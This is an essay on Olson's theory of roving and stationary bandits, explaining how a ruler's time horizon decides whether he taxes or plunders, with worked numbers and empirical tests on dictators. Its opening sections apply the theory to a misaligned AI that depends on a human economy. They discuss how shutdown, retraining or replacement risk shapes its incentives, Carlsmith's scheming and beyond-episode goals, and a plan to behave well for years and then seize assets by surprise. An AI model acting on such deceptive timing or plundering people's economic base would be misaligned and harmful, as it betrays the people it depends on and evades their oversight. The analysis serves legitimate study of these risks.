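# Roving and Stationary Bandits: Time Horizons and the Plunder of One's Own Economic Base, from Rulers to Misaligned AI

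## Why the time horizon matters to an AI that lives off a human economy

The theory of roving and stationary bandits is an economic account of how people with power over a territory treat the economy they live on. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) argued that a ruler who expects to stay taxes moderately and protects production, while a ruler who expects to be gone soon takes whatever can be carried off. Political scientists later tested the idea on dictators, and others applied it to fishing fleets and militias. More recently, the economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applied it to an AI stronger than any government. The question in all of these cases is how the length and security of an agent's hold on an economy affect whether it preserves that economy or strips it.

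The AI in this section is misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. This can happen without malice. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Thompson uses a harsher definition, under which the AI gives human welfare zero weight.

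Even an AI like that needs electricity and hardware. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed watching for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with enough robots and industry to keep copying themselves if every human died. The AIs of early 2026 were nowhere near that, since people maintained the power plants, the chip factories and the buildings that house the chips. An AI in this position is a dependent AI, and it has to choose how to treat the people it depends on.

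### Twenty a year or a hundred once

Suppose an agent has power over a working economy. It can take 20 a year and leave the economy able to produce another 20 the next year. Or it can take 100 at once, after which the economy yields only 2 a year. The units could be money, tonnes of copper or hours of computing.

The 100 comes out of a stock, which is whatever exists at a given moment, such as machines, inventories, savings and the copper already in the wires. The 20 comes out of a flow, which is what people produce with that stock over a year. People, capital and infrastructure together make up the agent's economic base. Taxing means taking part of the flow, while expropriating, or seizing, means taking the asset itself. For an AI, claiming a tenth of a data center's computing time would be a tax, and pulling the transformers out of the local grid for use elsewhere would be a seizure. A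 tax so heavy that nobody can afford repairs reduces the stock as well, but most cases are clearly one or the other.

The figure is only 2 a year afterwards because the missing machines no longer produce anything, and people who have just lost what they built have little reason to build again.

If the agent counts every year equally, seizing starts far ahead and taxing gradually catches up. Over five years, taxing brings in 100 and seizing 108. Over six years, taxing leads by 120 to 110, and its lead grows by 18 every year after that. Which strategy brings the agent more therefore depends on how many of the later years count. Olson's extreme case is a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year. Such a ruler gains by expropriating any convenient asset whose tax yield over that year is less than its total value.

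### Three ways to have a short horizon

An agent's time horizon is how far ahead it considers outcomes when making a choice. Writers on both rulers and AI use "short horizon" to mean at least three different conditions.

One is impatience, the preference for a gain now over the same gain later, even when the later gain is certain. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time preference" only for this and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will happen. Economists express impatience as a yearly rate. At a rate of 5%, a certain gain of 1 next year is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, today.

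Insecure tenure can also shorten an agent's time horizon. Tenure is the time an agent holds power over its economic base, and the replacement hazard is the chance, per year, that it loses that power. For a dictator, the hazard comes mostly from coups, revolts and illness. For an AI, it would include shutdown, replacement by a newer model, and retraining, which can end the AI's hold by changing its goals while the system keeps running. Even a perfectly patient agent has reason to discount next year's gain if its replacement hazard is high, because it may not be there to collect it.

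The Scottish economist John Rae had already drawn this distinction in 1834. In a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote, Rae called sailors and soldiers "prodigals" and observed that people who spend profusely in the West Indies live economically once they settle in the healthy parts of Europe. Presumably they became thrifty because they were more likely to live to enjoy their savings, not because their characters had changed.

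The remaining condition is a goal that ends soon. An agent with such a goal may be patient and secure but have no use for anything after a certain date. Human examples are a bit strained, but the condition is natural for AI, because developers train AI systems on bounded tasks and a system may come to care only about the task at hand.

### One number for impatience and insecurity

Impatience and insecure tenure have different causes, yet they enter the agent's choice in the same way. Consider a gain of 1 that falls due next year. The agent collects it only if it still holds the base, which happens with probability 1 minus the replacement hazard. If it has lost the base, it gets nothing. Impatience then shrinks the expected gain further, by a factor of 1 plus the rate of time preference. The result is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the agent puts on a gain one year later:

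discount factor = (1 − replacement hazard) / (1 + rate of time preference)

Econ-ARK's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth*, a set of course notes from Johns Hopkins University, derives this formula for consumers who face a constant chance of death. Applied to rulers, a constant hazard means that someone who has ruled for thirty years is no more likely to fall next year than someone who took over yesterday. The average remaining tenure is 1 divided by the hazard, so 20 years at a hazard of 5% and 2 years at 50%.

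The agent multiplies a gain two years away by the discount factor twice, a gain three years away three times, and so on. A payment of 20 now and in every later year has a total present value of 20 / (1 − discount factor). With a rate of time preference of 5%, the example gives the following results.

| Replacement hazard per year | Average remaining tenure | Discount factor | Value today of taking 20 a year | Value today of taking 100, then 2 a year |
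|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no end | 0.95 | 420 | 140 |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.90 | 210 | 119 |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 7 years | 0.82 | 109 | 109 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.48 | 38 | 102 |

The agent's character is the same in every row, but the value of taxing falls by more than nine tenths from top to bottom. The value of seizing falls by a little over a quarter, since most of it arrives at once. At a hazard of 5%, the agent does far better by taxing the base and leaving it intact, while at 50% it does far better by seizing it. The better choice changes at a hazard of one in seven, or about 14%.

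A fully secure agent would reach the same switching point if its rate of time preference were 22.5% instead of 5%. Behavior alone therefore does not reveal whether a ruler plunders out of insecurity or impatience, which makes the theory harder to test. Econ-ARK calls the two cases "virtually indistinguishable". The difference also matters for remedies, because outsiders can often change the replacement hazard by making a ruler's position more or less secure, but they have much less influence over impatience, at least in people. With an AI, developers might have some influence over both.

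The same equation appears in reinforcement learning, the method of training AI systems by rewarding them for what they do. Designers routinely set a discount factor, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can be interpreted as the chance of surviving each step. The factor is close to 1 when the hazard is very small, and as the hazard grows, the factor falls toward 0 and the agent becomes short-sighted. However, the discount factor in a developer's training code is not a reliable measure of the finished system's patience. Designers may choose the value to keep training stable, regardless of any chance of survival, and a trained system need not adopt the training objective as its own goal.

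The table assumes that the agent knows its hazard rate, but real rulers mostly do not. Fedus and colleagues take up a 1998 result from Sozou, that an agent unsure of its hazard rate should discount the distant future less steeply than one that is sure. Leaving impatience aside, an agent with a known, continuous hazard rate of 0.5 a year gives a gain ten years off a weight of under 1%. If the agent instead thinks the rate averages 0.5 but could well be much lower or higher (formally, an exponential distribution with that mean), the weight rises to about 17%. This is because an agent still in place after ten years probably had a low hazard rate all along. So a ruler who is unsure of the danger has more reason to look after the economy than one who knows it exactly, even when the average danger is the same.

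The hazard can also depend on how much the agent takes. In *Expected duration of the dictator or governing elite*, a section of CORE Econ's economics textbook, a dictator's chance of dismissal rises with the tax he collects. In the example, if taking 30 a year instead of 20 raised the hazard from 5% to 15%, the larger payment would be worth about 158 today, against 210 for the smaller one, so the agent would do better to take 20. *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation* (Grossman and Noh, 1990), which predates Olson's article, models a ruler whose worry about survival can lead to fairly benevolent policies, though a low chance of survival also makes future revenue worth less to the ruler. The agent may therefore restrain itself when taking more raises the hazard, but a hazard it can't influence only shortens its horizon.

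The formula gives zero value to anything that happens after the agent loses the base. This suits a dictator who cares only about his own consumption, but it suits an AI less well if its goal concerns the state of the world and its successor shares that goal, since the successor would keep using the base for the same ends. For such an AI, the relevant hazard is the chance of losing the base to someone with a different goal.

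### Goals with an end date

If a goal ends soon, the weight on later gains stays constant until the end date and then drops to zero. The formula does not fit this case because it uses a weight that shrinks by a steady fraction each year.

The AI case comes from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. It defines an episode as the period over which training directly pressures a model to do well. A model might end up caring only about reward within the episode, or it might acquire a "beyond-episode goal", such as getting as much reward as possible over all time. Carlsmith warns that people tend to conflate the two, though they are very different. Only a model with a beyond-episode goal has reason to care who controls the power plants next year. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents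 built for long tasks, uses "episode" differently, to mean one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. That may not match the period over which training directly pressures the model.

An end date changes the choice between 20 and 100. Suppose the agent has a ten-year goal, no impatience and no risk of replacement. Seizing at once brings 118 over the ten years and taxing throughout brings 200, but taxing for nine years and seizing in the tenth brings 280. For most of the period, this agent would look exactly like one with a permanent stake in the economy. A constant hazard never produces this pattern, because an agent that has reason to wait one year has the same reason the next. The plan relies on surprise. If people know the date, they will stop investing and start hiding things well before it, and the agent may then do better to seize early.

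An AI whose goal ends this afternoon gains nothing from what the economy produces next year, so it does best by taking whatever it can today. It would not necessarily go after the whole economy, because seizing things takes time and an asset like a copper mine would be of little use to it before the goal expired.

AI researchers also use "time horizon" as a measure of a model's ability. *The Horizon Gap* explains that it is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that an agent can complete at a fixed rate of reliability such as 50%. A system could manage week-long tasks and still care about nothing after the current one, so "horizon" here always refers to having a stake in how a long plan turns out, not to the ability to carry it out.

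### Restraint without goodwill

The arithmetic holds even if the agent doesn't care about anyone. Olson assumed that autocrats and elected leaders alike act from rational self-interest, and admitted that this was a "caricature". He compared the settled ruler to a rancher "who makes sure that his cattle are protected and given water", in contrast to a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison is not very comforting, because ranchers also raise cattle for slaughter.

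An agent that lives on 20 a year has reason to protect the people who produce the 20 and keep them healthy enough to work. That gives it no reason to look after someone who costs more to keep than they add, or to allow people more freedom than production needs. Goodwill could supply those motives in a ruler or an AI, and a ruler who spares the economy may be kind rather than patient. But the theory is about agents without goodwill, which is also what worries people about misaligned AI. Such an agent has this incentive to protect people only while next year's 20 depends on human work.

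## 1993 to 1996: Olson's theory of roving and stationary bandits

In his 1993 article, Olson first asked why most large societies have had governments. Everybody gains from a peaceful order, because people who expect thieves to take the harvest have little reason to plant. But order is a public good, which benefits everyone in a place whether or not they helped to provide it. In a band of fifty or a hundred hunter-gatherers, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can see whether the others are doing their part. Olson therefore expected small bands to keep the peace by agreement, and cited anthropologists who found that they do. In a society of a million people, anyone who works to keep order gets only about a millionth of the benefit of their effort. Olson concluded that large societies did not get their governments by agreement, and remarked that nobody had ever found one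 that did.

On this account, the people best at violence supplied order for what they could take in return, so they needed subjects who produced a surplus. A captive in a hunting band could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile, so bands had little reason to conquer each other or keep slaves. Once farming produced a surplus, other people became worth holding as an economic base.

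### A warlord and a bandit

Olson got the idea "by chance" from a book about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, men with private armies controlled much of China. They conquered territories, appointed themselves lords, taxed the people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was unusual in using his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the fairly large army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

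This seems odd at first, because Feng had no better claim to anyone's grain than White Wolf did, and he took it every year, while the bandits moved on.

The story is weak historical evidence. It rests on one biography, Olson himself qualifies it with "apparently", and his article gives no figures for what either man took. Olson uses the story to raise a puzzle, and his solution is an argument about incentives that has to be judged on its own merits.

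A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next gang will take whatever he leaves. The villagers expect to be robbed again, so they produce little that anyone could steal, and the bandits find little to take. Suppose one gang leader is strong enough to hold a valley and keep the others out. The grain he leaves on a farm this year feeds people he can tax next year. If he takes only a regular share, the villagers can count on keeping the rest, so they have a reason to plant more, save, and buy tools. He has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, because dead or maimed villagers produce less for him to tax. He also has a reason to pay for a road or an irrigation ditch out of his own takings if it would raise taxable income enough. He ends up richer than he was as a raider, and the villagers are better off too. Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", borrowing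 Adam Smith's image for self-interest that serves other people.

A bandit gains most from taking a smaller share when his share is very high. *Power and Prosperity*, published in 2000 after Olson's death, gives the example of a bandit who cuts his rate of "tax theft" from 95% to 90%. He gives up only about a nineteenth of his share. His subjects now keep 10 of every 100 they produce instead of 5, which doubles their reward for working, and output might well rise by a large multiple.

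### Why the thief needs a monopoly

To become stationary, a roving bandit must settle down and also be the only thief in the valley. The second condition is easy to overlook because Olson's story combines the two.

Suppose people in a valley would produce 100 if untaxed, and each percentage point of total taxation reduces their output by 1. A single taker collects the most by setting a rate of 50%, which leaves output at 50 and gives him 25. Now suppose there are two takers, both permanent and perfectly patient, each free to set his own rate. Each will settle on a third. The combined rate is then 67%, output falls to 33, and the two together collect 22. With ten such takers, each demands only 9%, but the combined rate is 91%. Output falls to about 9 and the joint take to about 8. The ten come close to ruining the valley even though all of them are patient and expect to stay, because each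 bears only a small part of the damage that his own demand does to output.

Azfar and McGuire likewise argue in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* that competing warlords do worse than they would by merging into one autocracy, and that people ruled by several oligarchs are worse off than they would be under one autocrat. So a long horizon alone does not produce restraint.

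### The encompassing interest

The lone taker has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, which is a stake in total output large enough that harming output harms the stakeholder. The ten takers lack this. The size of the interest is the share of any change in national income that the stakeholder gains or loses. Someone who robs a shop takes all the money in the till because one robbery has a negligible effect on the country's prosperity, and the country's prosperity has a negligible effect on the robber. An autocrat who takes a third of all output, by contrast, loses a third of whatever output he destroys.

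Special interest groups fall near the robber's end of the scale. Olson estimated that the typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. A lobby of that size has reason to keep pressing for favors until each dollar it gains costs the country about a hundred. Lobbies can also last a very long time, which again shows how much incentives depend on the size of the stake rather than its duration.

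The article opens with a villager in southern Italy who defended monarchy on the ground that the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it". Olson agreed that ownership gives the king a reason to maintain the country, but the comparison leaves out how much he charges. The king owns every house and field, and in effect the people as well, so he can charge his subjects as much as a monopolist can get.

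An autocrat's revenue first rises with the tax rate and then falls, once the tax discourages so much work that a bigger share of a smaller total is worth less. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun had sensed this, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter had set it out clearly. A self-interested autocrat chooses the rate that brings in the most revenue. In the worked example in *Power and Prosperity*, a bandit who lowers the rate from 51% to 50% sees output rise from 98 to 100. His take barely changes, from 49.98 to 50, so he has reached that rate. His subjects' income after tax rises from about 48 to 50, but he ignores that gain when making his decision.

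Olson believed real autocrats went this far. His examples were the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire, which may have gone past the peak. He also thought personal luxuries were a minor part of their spending. Palaces are expensive, but armies cost more, and there is no natural limit to how much territory a ruler can want.

### Long live the king

The argument so far concerns a ruler who expects to stay. Many of the investments that make an economy rich, such as orchards, mills and long-term loans, take years to pay off. Olson argued that to collect the most tax in the long run, the ruler must not seize these assets, and must enforce contracts impartially and keep the currency sound. He must plan for an indefinite future, and his subjects must believe that he does.

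A ruler who looks no further than next year gains by seizing assets, defaulting on his debts and printing money, and he has no reason to enforce long-term contracts. If he has no reason to consider the society's later output at all, his incentives are those of a roving bandit, "and that is what ...". Even a king who has lived in one palace all his life becomes a roving bandit, in Olson's sense, once he stops expecting to be there next year.

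A note to the article adds that a ruler's time horizon depends on how secure his hold is on a particular territory. If a war makes the border uncertain, his horizon for a frontier province shortens, even if he is confident that he will still rule somewhere. Olson connected this with the finding that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland enclosed by deserts, mountains or coasts, where a conqueror could expect to keep what he had taken and the people he defeated had nowhere else to go.

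Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to mean it when they shout "long live the king". They also have a reason to favor dynasties, because a king who cares about his heirs cares about output after his own death. Olson offered this as one explanation for why hereditary rule was so common, even though a king's son is almost certainly not the most talented person for the job.

The other explanation concerns succession crises. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate a body strong enough to choose the next ruler and enforce its choice, because such a body could also remove him. So when he dies, nobody has the power to settle who succeeds him, and everyone with property has to worry about who will win. They worry less if people already agree that the eldest son comes next.

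Olson called the old concern for the king's health "perhaps the most interesting evidence" on time horizons. This evidence is suggestive at best, because kings wanted dynasties for reasons of their own and courtiers who wished them long life had jobs to protect. The confiscations and debased coinages that Olson described as "almost beyond counting" show that monarchs often plundered, but not that insecure monarchs plundered more. Showing that requires comparing many rulers, which political scientists began to do a few years later. Critics also brought up Stalin and Mao, who were secure in office and did enormous economic damage.

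### Promises nobody can enforce

Olson wrote that an autocrat's promises "are never completely credible", even if the autocrat is patient and sincere. A king who wants his subjects to build mills may promise never to seize one, but no judge can hold him to his word, because a king whom a judge could overrule would not be an autocrat. The king may also fall ill, lose his heir or face a revolt, and then no longer care whether there are mills in the next decade.

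Tenure therefore affects the economy by changing both what the ruler wants to do and what his subjects expect him to do. If a ruler is secure and patient but his subjects wrongly think he is about to fall, they won't build, so the country will be poor and he will collect less than he would if they expected him to stay.

Elected leaders often have shorter terms than dictators, so on this theory they ought to be worse rulers. Olson conceded that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency because of these short terms. But courts that can rule against the government protect property whoever is in office, so owners do not have to guess how long a leader will last. As evidence, Olson cited the trusts that people in stable democracies set up for great-grandchildren, and the tendency of capital to flee to these countries even though they already have plenty of it. Some dictators preside over fast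 growth, but Olson expected it to last for only one or two reigns. He claimed that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property.

### The model of 1996

Olson described the 1993 article as the intuitive, non-technical version of the theory. McGuire and Olson (1996) added a formal model and proofs in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Gordon Tullock had already treated dictatorship and war as problems for economics in *The Social Dilemma* (1974), when most of his colleagues were studying democracies. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, credits Engineer (1989) with the first model of a ruler who runs the state for profit, followed by Findlay (1990).

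The ruler in the 1996 model chooses a tax rate, t, and an amount to spend on public goods, G. With those public goods the economy could produce a potential output, Y(G), if taxes discouraged nobody. Taxes do discourage people, so they produce only a fraction of it, r(t), which falls as t rises. Actual national income is r(t) · Y(G), and the ruler takes the share t. After paying for the public goods he has

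t · r(t) · Y(G) − G

and he makes this as large as he can.

The ruler's optimal tax rate satisfies r(t) + t · r′(t) = 0, where r′(t), the change in r as the tax rises, is negative. Revenue peaks at this rate. G does not appear in the equation, so the ruler picks the same tax rate however much he spends on public goods.

For public goods, the condition is t · r(t) · Y′(G) = 1, where Y′(G) is the potential output that one more unit of spending adds. The last unit he spends brings exactly one unit back in tax. Dividing both sides by t gives

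r(t) · Y′(G) = 1 / t

The left side is the amount by which the last unit of spending raises actual national income. Under this reciprocal rule, the ruler stops spending on public goods when one more unit would raise national income by the reciprocal of his share. A ruler who takes a third of national income stops when one more unit would add three. He wouldn't build a bridge that costs 1 and adds 2 to national income, because he would get back only two thirds of a unit.

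The same number, 1/t, applies to taxation. Suppose the ruler raises the tax rate enough to collect one more unit if people didn't change their behavior. They do, and at his preferred rate their reaction lowers national income by 1/t. His share of that loss is t times 1/t, or one unit, which cancels the gain. At a lower tax rate, the loss per extra unit would be smaller, so he would keep raising the rate. Azfar and McGuire use a more general version, in which output depends jointly on taxes and public goods, and get the same two reciprocals.

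As an example, let r(t) = 1 − t, so that each percentage point of tax discourages one percent of potential output, and let Y(G) = 40√G, so that public goods help a great deal at first and then less and less. Revenue is proportional to t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2. The condition for public goods becomes 1/2 · 1/2 · 20/√G = 1, so √G = 5 and G = 25. Potential output is 200, but people produce only 100. The ruler takes 50 in tax, spends 25 on public goods and keeps 25. His last unit of spending adds 1/2 · 20/5 = 2 to national income, which matches the reciprocal rule.

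### When the rulers also work for a living

McGuire and Olson then compared the autocrat with a ruling majority that also earns wages and profits in the market. When taxes reduce output, such a majority loses both tax revenue and market income. They proved that it always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. A majority that earns a large enough fraction of market income has what they called a "super-encompassing" interest. It redistributes nothing to itself and provides public goods at the ideal level.

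The same simple functions give the following results for a ruling group that maximizes its own after-tax earnings plus the tax money left after paying for public goods.

| Who rules | Tax rate | Public goods | National income | Left for the rulers after public goods | Everyone's earnings after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market earnings | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| A group with a fifth of market earnings | 37.5% | 39 | 156 | 20 | 98 |
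| A group with a third or more | 25% | 56 | 225 | 0 | 169 |

The threshold of one third is specific to this example, and other functions would give a different one. People under the autocrat earn less than a third of what they would under the broadest ruling group, even though he follows the policy that the theory identifies as best for a ruler in his position. The rulers in the table do not differ in patience or tenure, so neither explains the gap. The stationary bandit compares well with little other than anarchy, where income in this model would be close to zero.

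The prediction about public goods is less solid than the one about taxes. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, let people choose between work and leisure, which the 1996 model did not. Heavy taxation could then shrink the tax base so much that the government invested more in public capital to make up part of the loss, and an autocrat might provide more of it than a benevolent government would.

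Skaperdas raised a more basic doubt about whether the subjects gain anything. In McGuire and Olson's model, the ruler announces a tax rate and the producers respond by working more or less. Skaperdas argued that in practice a ruler can also use guards against the producers, so the producers will spend effort protecting themselves from the ruler, just as they did from bandits. In a simple model of anarchy, half the population turns to banditry, producers spend half their time guarding what they make, and each person ends up with 1/4 of what a full-time producer could make in safety. A single ruler who hires guards gets rid of the bandits and total output rises by 60%, but the ruler takes the whole increase and the producers still get 1/4 each. If the ruler is better at extracting than the bandits were, the producers get 4/27, or about 0.15, which leaves them worse off than under anarchy.

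So Feng's subjects may have had good reason to prefer him, but the fact that he settled down isn't enough to show that they did. That depends on whether he left them with more than they could have hidden from White Wolf.

### A model without time

The 1996 model is static. The ruler picks one tax rate and one level of spending, and output and tax revenue arrive at once. The model leaves out his tenure, the risk that he is replaced, and any capital he could seize. Skaperdas pointed out that it contains no formal argument for the superiority of stationary over roving bandits, and credited Grossman and Noh with working out how a ruler's policies and his horizon affect each other. McGuire acknowledged the same limitation in the 2015 extension, which assumes that the ruler keeps power indefinitely and at no cost. The length of time over which the ruler maximizes is one of the "fascinating issues"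 it leaves aside.

The 1996 model therefore covers monopoly and the size of a stake, but the claim about time horizons, which is the part people remember, was still argued only in words.

Suppose the ruler in the example pays for public goods this year but they raise output only next year, so he multiplies next year's tax revenue by his discount factor. His best tax rate is still 50%, and his best spending on public goods is 25 times the discount factor squared. With a rate of time preference of 5% and a replacement hazard of 5% a year, he spends 20 and next year's income is 90. At a hazard of 50%, he spends under 6 and next year's income is 48. On these assumptions, an insecure ruler taxes at the same rate as a secure one but spends less on public goods such as roads.

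Plunder still doesn't appear in the example, because the people in it own nothing that lasts. They produce in response to each year's tax, so there is nothing from earlier years to take. In the 2015 version, as McGuire describes it, the government announces its policy, the citizens respond, and the game ends. The game therefore leaves out what a mill owner worries about, which is that the ruler can change his mind once the mill is built.

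### Seizing one plant

Olson's rule for that move is to seize whatever would yield less in tax over the ruler's tenure than it is worth. Working through the rule with numbers shows that it doesn't separate secure rulers from insecure ones.

A plant that earns 10 a year forever is worth 10/0.05, or 200, at an interest rate of 5%. A ruler who taxes those earnings at 50% gets 5 a year, which is worth 100 if he and his heirs rule forever. Even with an infinite tenure, the tax yield is worth less than the plant at any tax rate under 100%. A ruler who followed the rule exactly would therefore seize every plant, however secure he was.

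A 50% tax splits a plant's value into two claims worth 100 each, the ruler's and the owner's. If the ruler seizes the plant, he adds the owner's claim to his own. Nobody can unbuild the plant, so he comes out ahead if nothing else changes. A longer tenure makes taxing more attractive, but never more attractive than seizing the plant.

Something else has to hold him back. Either the plant loses value when he seizes it, or the seizure stops other people from building.

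Loss of value is the easier case to calculate. The ruler may not know how to run the plant, the engineers may leave, or he may have to sell it quickly to a buyer who wonders whether he will seize it again. Suppose seizure therefore brings him only 80. Five a year for n years is worth 100 · (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) today, which passes 80 at about 33 years, longer than all but a few rulers can count on. A ruler who faces the same risk of being replaced every year needs a longer expected tenure, because he might fall at any time. His risk has to be below 1.2% a year, which means an average remaining tenure of 85 years.

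| What seizure brings in | Guaranteed years in office at which taxing wins | Replacement hazard below which taxing wins | Average remaining tenure at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 16% | 6 years |
| 40 | 11 | 6.7% | 15 years |
| 60 | 19 | 3.1% | 33 years |
| 80 | 33 | 1.2% | 85 years |
| 90 | 48 | 0.5% | 190 years |
| 100 or more | never | none | none |

The kind of asset affects whether a ruler gains more by seizing or taxing at least as much as the length of his reign does. Assets such as silver or grain in a warehouse keep most of their value when seized, so on these terms almost no realistic ruler is secure enough to gain more by taxing them. But if a factory is worth little without its owner, even a ruler with only five or six years left in power does better to leave it with him.

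This assumes that the ruler can turn the plant into money before he loses power. If he can only keep it and run it, his time horizon doesn't affect the choice. Seizing the plant would bring him all its earnings for as long as he rules, while taxing it would bring him half over the same period, so seizing is better only if the plant earns more than 5 a year under his management. A short horizon encourages seizure when the asset can be sold, shipped abroad or used up quickly, and matters much less when it can't.

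The other restraint is how other property owners react. Olson noted in the article, though he didn't include it in the rule, that subjects who fear expropriation invest less, which lowers tax collections in the long run. Suppose the ruler gets the full 200. If he is perfectly secure, he has given up taxes worth 100, so he is 100 ahead. Someone about to build a similar plant would also have paid taxes worth 100 over the years. If the seizure deters that one investor, it cancels the ruler's gain, and if it deters a second, he takes a loss.

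For a ruler certain to leave in ten years, the taxes from each plant are worth only 39. The seizure leaves him 161 ahead, and he would lose money overall only if it frightened off at least five investors. A ruler with one year left would have to frighten off about forty.

The ruler's time horizon matters here, as Olson argued, because a seizure can deter other owners from building plants that he could tax later. Whether it does depends on what those owners conclude. If the ruler can persuade them that the victim was a special case, perhaps a traitor, they may go on building and he keeps the gain. If they already expect the worst and have stopped building, another seizure deters nobody, and even a patient ruler has no reason to hold back.

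## 1996 to the 2010s: Do longer-lasting rulers protect property better?

If Olson was right about time horizons, property should be safer under a dictator who expects to last than under one who expects to fall. Olson and three co-authors tested this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which compared the tenure of rulers around the world with six measures of how safe property was, using data from 1969 to 1990.

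They expected the leader's own time horizon to matter mainly in dictatorships, and the age of the political system to matter mainly in democracies, because courts restrain elected leaders but not autocrats.

To separate the two, they sorted each country in each year into one of five classes, by whether competitive elections chose the chief executive and whether the legislature had real power. They treated the bottom two classes as autocracies and the top two as democracies, and dropped the few cases in the middle. Most communist countries are missing from the sample.

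Nobody records how long an autocrat expects to last, so Clague and colleagues used his years in power so far as a stand-in. They reasoned that officers obey an autocrat because they expect other officers to obey, and that this expectation grows stronger the longer he rules. Data on coups from 1948 to 1982 fit this reasoning. The chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of years in power, so going from 2 years to 4 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

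They also counted how long the ruling group had held power, without restarting the count when a king's son or a party colleague took over peacefully. About 30% of handovers were of this kind.

### Measuring the safety of property

Seizure, default, inflation and weak courts can each make property unsafe, so no single measure is enough.

The most unusual of the six is contract-intensive money, the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of in cash:

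contract-intensive money = (M2 − C) / M2

M2 is a broad measure of the money supply, covering cash and most bank deposits, and C is the cash outside banks. If people hold 100 in total and 30 of it is cash, the measure is 0.70. Depositors have to trust the bank to repay them, the courts to make it repay, and the government to leave their accounts alone. Cash requires much less trust, so people who fear for their property hold more of it. The measure is useful because it reflects what people do with their own money, but it also rises as banking technology improves, which is one reason Clague and colleagues controlled for income per person and the passage of time.

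Two more measures are indexes from firms that sell risk ratings to foreign investors. The International Country Risk Guide covers matters such as expropriation and corruption, and Business Environmental Risk Intelligence covers contract enforcement and nationalization. The remaining three are bankers' ratings of how likely a government is to repay its debts, the rate of inflation, and the premium people pay for foreign currency on the black market.

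### What eight more years went with

When Clague and colleagues compared autocrats with each other, longer tenure went with better scores on all six measures. Three of these links were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce links that strong. But a country might have both short-lived rulers and unsafe property for another reason, such as deep ethnic divisions. So Clague and colleagues also compared each country with itself over time, which controls for anything about the country that doesn't change. The table gives their estimates for an autocrat who goes from 2 years in power to 10.

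| Measure | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-intensive money | 2.1 percentage points higher | yes |
| International Country Risk Guide (0 to 50) | 0.8 higher | yes |
| Business Environmental Risk Intelligence (0 to 16) | 0.9 higher | yes |
| Bankers' credit rating (0 to 100) | 0.9 higher | no |
| Inflation | about 2 percentage points lower | yes |
| Black-market currency premium (logarithm) | 0.09 lower | yes |

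The estimates all have the sign Olson predicted, but the changes are small, and income makes a far bigger difference. In the comparison across autocrats, the predicted share of contract-intensive money after ten years of rule is 56% where income is $500 per person and 75% where it is $2,500. The logarithm also builds in the assumption that the early years matter most, so the smaller gains after year 10 are partly a product of the method.

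Two further results fit the theory better than they fit the idea that experienced leaders generally protect property better. The link with tenure was strong for full dictators but mostly absent for autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature. Among democratic leaders, again within the same country, longer tenure went with significantly better scores on only one measure and slightly worse scores on four.

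### New and old democracies

Property was not safe in new democracies. In a country with an income of $2,500 per person, the predicted score on the Country Risk Guide is 6 for a two-year-old democracy and 17 for a dictator in his second year. After 25 years, both scores are close to 20. New autocrats do better than new democracies on four of the six measures, while 25-year-old democracies do better than autocrats who have ruled that long on four.

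Clague and colleagues concluded that lasting democracies protect property better than any other kind of government. These predictions don't quite support that, since a 25-year autocrat still leads on both investor indexes. But few dictators last 25 years, and many democracies last much longer.

In the 21 countries that switched between democracy and autocracy during the period, property was, if anything, safer under autocracy. But several of the autocracies, including Chile's, Uruguay's and Turkey's, carried out market reforms and then handed over power when the economy was doing well, while elected governments tended to fall when it was doing badly. The new democracies were also more unequal and more violent than the established ones. A follow-up chapter by Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1997), *Democracy, Autocracy and the Institutions Supportive of Economic Growth*, nonetheless suggested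 that where stable democracy is out of reach, a durable autocrat who maximizes his long-run taxes may be the best available protector of property, though 21 countries are too few to support this strongly.

### Kings, generals and party bosses

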